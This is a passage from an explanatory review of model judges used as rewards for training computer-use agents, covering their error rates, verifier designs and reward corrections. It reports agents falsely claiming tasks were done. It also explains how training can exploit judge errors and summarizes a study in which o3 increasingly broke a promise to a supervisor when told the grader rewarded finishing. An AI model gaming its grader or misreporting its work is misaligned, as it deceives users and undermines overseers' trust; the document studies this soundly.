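| Qwen2.5-VL-72B judge | 88.8% | 39.9% | 25.9% |

More accurate rewards produced better agents. The rules' lead is partly built in, because the agent that learned from them was trained on the same test it later took. The comparison between the judges is fairer. A 3.4-point difference in their accuracy accompanied a difference of 2.8 to 5.5 points in success on the easy tasks.

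The GPT-5.2 and Qwen judges were equally accurate but made different mistakes. GPT-5.2 had a precision of 93.7% and Qwen 80.2%, so Qwen accepted more failures. When the best version of each agent was compared, the one trained with GPT-5.2 did 2.7 points better on the easy tasks, which suggests that false positives do more harm in training than false negatives. But the two agents were tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training, and Wang and colleagues call the result suggestive.

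The training method offers a plausible explanation. The agent makes eight attempts at a task, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight fail and the judge correctly gives each a 0, the agent learns nothing from the group. But if the judge wrongly accepts one, training reinforces only that failure. If only one attempt succeeds and the judge misses it, the agent just loses a chance to learn. On an easy task, however, a missed success can do harm. If all eight attempts succeed but the judge misses one, training discourages a good attempt.

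Other work supports this. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* that false positives were common when vision-language models supplied the rewards. Without correction for errors, these rewards worked less well than a reward that did not use such a model.

Researchers can try to reduce false positives by giving the judge better evidence. For phone agents, *GSAR* (2026) proposes a judge that checks for specific interface elements found on the final screens of successful attempts.

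They can also adjust the reward for known error rates, as *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) proposes. A standard correction replaces the verdict v, which is 1 or 0, with (v − f) / (1 − m − f). If m is 0.2 and f is 0.1, an accepted attempt receives a reward of about 1.29 and a rejected one about −0.14. The average reward is then 1 for a real success and 0 for a real failure.

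The correction becomes unreliable as m + f approaches 1, because the denominator approaches zero and small errors in the estimated rates produce large errors in the reward. Researchers also need human labels to estimate the rates. These rates may change during training, because the agent reaches screens it seldom saw before as it improves, and the judge may make different mistakes on them.

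## What a judge's verdict can and cannot specify as a reward

Training an agent on a judge's verdicts makes sense only if the verdicts measure what the user wanted. The case for this in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* has four steps:

1. Real websites and phones give an agent no reward.
2. People cannot write a test for every task.
3. A general-purpose model can recognize success from the instruction and the record of the attempt.
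4. The model's verdict can therefore stand in for the missing reward.

The last step also makes two unsafe assumptions: that "success" or "failure" covers everything the user cares about, and that the judge stays accurate while an agent trains on its verdicts.

### Tests that models write

A website gives an agent some feedback, but not a ready-made reward. An online shop shows an error message when a card fails and a confirmation page after a purchase. But the confirmation page looks the same whether or not the agent bought the right product, because the shop has no record of what the user asked for.

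The claim about tests is true of people, but a model can write tests too. *VeriCUA*, by researchers at Google and the University of Hong Kong, compared a plain vision-language judge with a model that wrote a checking program for each task and ran it on the device. On phone tasks, desktop tasks and scientific software, the programs' agreement with the official tests was 2.5 to 5.3 points higher than the judge's. But on the scientific software, about half of the attempts that the programs accepted had failed. A program could check the wrong place for results if the model wrote it without first inspecting the application.

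Like many of WebArena's tests, these programs need access that outsiders rarely have on a real website. A judge that reads the record of the attempt is therefore still one of the few options there.

### Why the 2024 judges made mistakes

To find out why their judges failed, Pan and colleagues read 30 wrong verdicts and 20 correct ones from each judge on WebArena. They rounded each cause's share of the errors to the nearest 5%, and the three main causes do not account for every error.

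| Cause of wrong verdict | GPT-4V | Captioner + GPT-4 | Captioner + Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen content lost or misread | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Mistake in reasoning | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Ambiguous task or success criteria | 30% | 30% | 10% |

Most of the errors came from faulty reasoning, and models' reasoning has improved a great deal since 2024. The low figure for ambiguity with Mixtral is misleading because the researchers counted an error as ambiguity only if the judge had read the screen and reasoned correctly, and Mixtral often failed before that point. A better reasoner would therefore make fewer errors in total, but a larger share of them would come from ambiguity.

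GPT-4V disagreed with WebArena's tests on 19.4% of attempts, and 30% of those disagreements, or about 6% of all attempts, did not come from errors in reading or reasoning. Even if it had read and reasoned perfectly, it would have agreed with the tests only about 94% of the time. This rough estimate rests on about nine verdicts, so it could easily be off by several points.

The researchers read 20 correct verdicts from each judge and found wrong reasoning behind about 10% of them, or only two per judge. Such a verdict gives the right reward for that attempt, but the same reasoning may give the wrong reward for the next one. For example, if the task is to find the total of the latest canceled order, a judge might accept the total of any canceled order without checking for a more recent one. Its verdict would be right whenever the agent happened to open the latest one.

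### What the instruction leaves open

Ambiguity is a fault in the specification. Suppose a user placed one order on Monday and canceled it on Friday, and placed another on Tuesday and canceled it on Wednesday. "My latest canceled order" could mean the order placed last or the one canceled last. A better model may notice both readings and may know which one people usually mean, but it can't tell from the screen which one this user meant. Somebody has to choose a reading, or the agent has to ask the user.

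A judge can miss a requirement even when the instruction is clear. In the cereal case from Lù and colleagues, the judge counted a product left in the cart as bought. If that verdict were used as a reward, the agent would learn to stop after adding the product to the cart.

In another of their cases, a user of office software asked for a search filter that included a particular ID. The agent tried several times without success, then wrote in its reasoning that it had applied the filter. The judge repeated this claim and accepted the attempt. The instruction was clear, but the judge treated the agent's account as evidence that the filter had been applied. The 2024 judges could make the same mistake because they also received the agent's reply to the user.

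The word "buy" can mean different things on different benchmarks. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* includes a task to find a recommended face wash and buy it on Amazon. One criterion is to take the purchase "up to (but not beyond) the Critical Point", apparently the step that commits the user to the order. An agent that stopped just before paying could pass this task and fail the cereal one. Both rules are reasonable, since a benchmark can let agents spend imaginary money on a copied shop but not on the real Amazon. However, an agent could not tell from the word "buy" which rule applied.

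### What a yes-or-no verdict leaves out

Suppose one agent buys the right cereal, and another buys it but also signs the user up for a subscription. A judge that checks only for the cereal gives both a 1. Now suppose a login page blocks two agents, and one reports the problem while the other invents an answer. Both get a 0, so the reward does not favor the honest agent.

The per-step ratings in the 2024 paper help only a little, because a wasted click and an unwanted purchase get the same negative value.

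An obvious remedy is to ask the judge about side effects separately, as Lù and colleagues did. In four versions of a judge built on GPT-4o mini, the side-effect warnings had a precision of only about 7%, so a penalty based on them would mostly have punished agents that had caused no side effects. The same judges were much better at detecting when an agent was repeating itself, with precision between 78% and 93%.

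### Writing the criteria first

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, published in April 2026 by researchers at Microsoft and Browserbase, addresses several of these problems with its Universal Verifier. A model first writes a list of criteria from the instruction alone. In early versions, the model wrote and scored the criteria in a single query, and it tended to write criteria that the agent had already met.

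Criteria written in advance can require things the user didn't request. For a task about finding a concert and then the artists' songs on Spotify, an early version required ticket details and web links, so the researchers instructed the model to include only what the task needs. Some criteria apply only under certain conditions. If the user wants organic blueberries, or ordinary ones when the shop has no organic ones, the verifier drops whichever criterion turns out not to apply.

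It then finds the screenshots most relevant to each criterion and gives two scores. The process score measures how well the agent worked:

process score = points earned / points available

Only the criteria that apply count toward either total. The outcome score is 1 if a reasonable user would consider the task done and 0 otherwise. An agent that finds the right product but can't add it to the cart because a login page blocks it can get a full process score and an outcome score of 0. An agent that gives up after one try also loses process points.

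A separate check covers side effects, since nobody can list them all beforehand. In one case, a user wanted to compare delivery times for a car part at two shops, and the check detected that the agent had also put the part in a cart. Such an unrequested action nearly always makes the outcome a failure, but it lowers the process score only in proportion to its seriousness.

The researchers compared the outcome scores with human labels. In a set of 140 attempts, the verifier accepted 1% of the failures and missed 32% of the successes. In a set of 106, it accepted 8% of the failures and missed 31% of the successes. The 8% is probably the better estimate for new tasks, because the researchers had used the 140 attempts to develop the verifier. Even 8% may be too low, since the people who labeled the 106 attempts could see the verifier's criteria.

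A false-positive rate of 8% also does not guarantee clean training data. The reported accuracy and error rates imply that only about 16% of the 106 attempts had succeeded, so about 60% of the attempts the judge accepted were real successes. On the other set, where successes were much more common, nearly every accepted attempt was a real success.

Human labels also vary. Two people labeled each of the 106 attempts and disagreed about the outcome of 22. An expert working with the Microsoft researchers also reviewed 30 attempts that Lù and colleagues' experts had marked as successes, and rejected 8 of them. In one of these, the user wanted the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent had opened one that showed a phone screenshot. The original label looks like an oversight, but other disagreements come from different ideas of success. For example, under the Universal Verifier's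 rules, an agent is not penalized for rounding $5.95 to $6 or for booking a table through a different service from the one the user named, but some users would not accept these results.

### Checking what the agent changed

*VeriCUA*, from October 2026, deals with false reports by looking for independent evidence. When it has access to the device, it first inspects the application, writes a list of requirements, and then chooses what to check: the screen, a file, a database or a setting. The agent's statements can suggest where to look but can't by themselves show that a requirement has been met. Under this rule, the false report about the search filter would not have been enough for a "success" verdict.

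One phone task required a single video, but the agent recorded three clips and reported that it had finished. The plain judge and the model-written program both accepted the attempt, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's storage. Its instructions require it to read numbers exactly, so "one video" means exactly one. The Universal Verifier is less strict and allows small departures, which shows that a judge's designers still decide part of what counts as success.

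VeriCUA can also abstain when the evidence is insufficient. The table shows its results when it has access to the device, scored against the benchmarks' own tests. Overall accuracy counts an abstention as a verdict of failure.

| Tasks | Overall accuracy | Share of attempts decided | Accuracy when it decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone (AndroidWorld) | 90.5% | 82% | 95.1% |
| Desktop (OSWorld) | 79.5% | 78% | 88.7% |
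| Scientific software (ScienceBoard) | 86.4% | 70% | 91.6% |

Letting the verifier abstain suits training, because researchers can leave out the undecided attempts instead of giving them a doubtful reward. But if the verifier keeps abstaining on one kind of task, the agent will learn little about that kind.

The desktop results may understate the judge's accuracy. The researchers estimate that about 18 of its 28 false positives were successes that the official test wrongly rejected.

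On the phone tasks, VeriCUA reached a verdict on 82% of attempts when it had access to stored data and 45% when it had only the screen, with the same number of false positives. Its reliance on stored data limits its use on real websites, where most of the decisive data is on the company's servers. It also used 150,000 to 208,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per recorded WebArena attempt, compared with at most 61,000 for three simpler judges together.

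### A better design or a better model

The Microsoft researchers attribute the Universal Verifier's results to its design more than to its model. To test this, they gave two older judges the same model, GPT-5.2. They measured agreement with people using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

| Judge, all with GPT-5.2 | Kappa, 140 attempts | Kappa, 106 attempts |
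|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| WebJudge | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier | 0.64 | 0.58 |

The newer model mostly made the older judges stricter. On the 140 attempts, switching WebVoyager's judge from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 cut the share of failures it accepted from 45% to 10%, but raised the share of successes it missed from 24% to 44%.

Wang and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in MobileJudgeBench, their test of judges for phone agents. They compared five existing designs with a simple judge that reads the list of actions and up to 48 screenshots from across the attempt. The simple judge was the most accurate with three of five models and came within 1.2 points of the best with the other two. Across all six designs, judge design explained 49% of the variation in accuracy and the model explained 21%. Without the two weakest designs, design explained 11%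 and the model 49%.

The two findings can be reconciled. The simple phone judge already had screenshots from the whole attempt, and those are probably all the evidence a judge needs for many phone tasks. Extra steps help when they supply missing information, such as a clear list of requirements or evidence from the middle of a long attempt.

Results in *VeriCUA* support this reading. On 1,019 recorded attempts with human labels, a single query to Gemini 3 Flash was right 87.0% of the time, and VeriCUA with the same model was right 87.2% of the time. On the 284 hardest attempts, the single query was right 57.0% of the time and VeriCUA 70.4%. A single query to Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, closed nearly all of that gap, scoring 69.7% on the hard attempts and 89.7% overall. VeriCUA's more elaborate design was worth using only on difficult attempts, and mainly with a weaker model.

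### Errors that training can exploit

How much a judge's errors matter in training depends on whether they are random. If the judge's miss rate m and false-positive rate f are the same for every kind of attempt, an agent with success rate b gets an average reward of

b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f = f + b(1 − m − f)

As long as m + f is less than 1, the average reward rises with b. The errors slow training down, but the agent can raise its average reward only by succeeding more often.

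A real judge makes more errors on some kinds of attempts than on others. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a judge rejects 20% of successful attempts, accepts 60% of those that stop at the shopping cart and accepts 7% of other failures. If one failure in 20 stops at the cart, the overall false-positive rate is about 10%. But an agent that tries to complete the purchase and succeeds 30% of the time gets an average reward of about 0.29, while one that always stops at the cart gets 0.60 and never succeeds. So training teaches the agent to stop at the cart, and the false-positive rate rises toward 60%. An error rate measured before training can therefore be a poor guide to the reward's quality afterward.

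There is good evidence that different judges make the same mistakes. When the five existing designs all used the model Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Wang and colleagues found 78 attempts out of 931 that at least four of the designs had judged wrongly. If the designs had erred independently at their measured rates, there would have been about 4. In 71 of the 78, the judges had accepted a failure, often because they overlooked a condition such as "nearest" or accepted a partly finished task. A majority vote among these designs would not have corrected these errors.

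An agent may repeat a rewarded mistake without any representation of the judge. More worryingly, it may learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, even when its users or developers want something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found evidence that reinforcement learning can have this effect. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents about what the grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted. Some copies were trained on documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, and others on documents saying the reverse.

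In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for the task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports how often each version broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what the grader supposedly rewarded. Preferences about coding style gave a similar result on average, although the increase was small or uncertain on some tests. When the documents set the users against the leadership, with no grader involved, the model's behavior changed much less over training.

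These were mainly coding tasks, so the study does not show that a web agent trained on a judge's verdicts would behave the same way. In DigiRL's human check, people rated the trained agent only about three points lower than the judge did, which is mildly reassuring, but the tasks were easy to judge. The danger is greater when the judge is often wrong. An agent that follows the judge and one that follows the user behave alike wherever the judge is right, so a high score from that judge does not show which kind of agent earned it.

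### What the authors left to people

Pan and colleagues called their judges "far from perfect". In their ethics statement, they warned that an agent with free use of a browser might gain access to passwords, financial information or private messages. They wrote that people would still need to evaluate and oversee such agents, and they hoped their work would "supplement, rather than supplant" human efforts.

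Pan, Suhr and their co-authors did not use the judge's written explanations, but they also suggested that later work could train agents on them or use them for scalable oversight. Scalable oversight means helping people supervise AI systems whose work is too extensive or difficult for them to check unaided.

The Universal Verifier's human study offers some evidence for the second idea. After labeling the 106 attempts, the annotators saw the verifier's verdicts and reasons and could revise their labels. They changed about one in six of their outcome judgments, with 31 of the 34 changes going from success to failure. One annotator had given credit to an agent that found the names of the requested maps but never passed them on to the user. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* quotes the annotator's new distinction between "found the info" and "delivered the info".

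Explanations can mislead people as well as help them. Only one of the 34 changes went against the verifier, and without an independent answer key, the study could not show how often people had corrected a mistake in the other cases and how often they had simply deferred to the verifier. An explanation is most useful when it points to a particular screenshot or file that the person can check.
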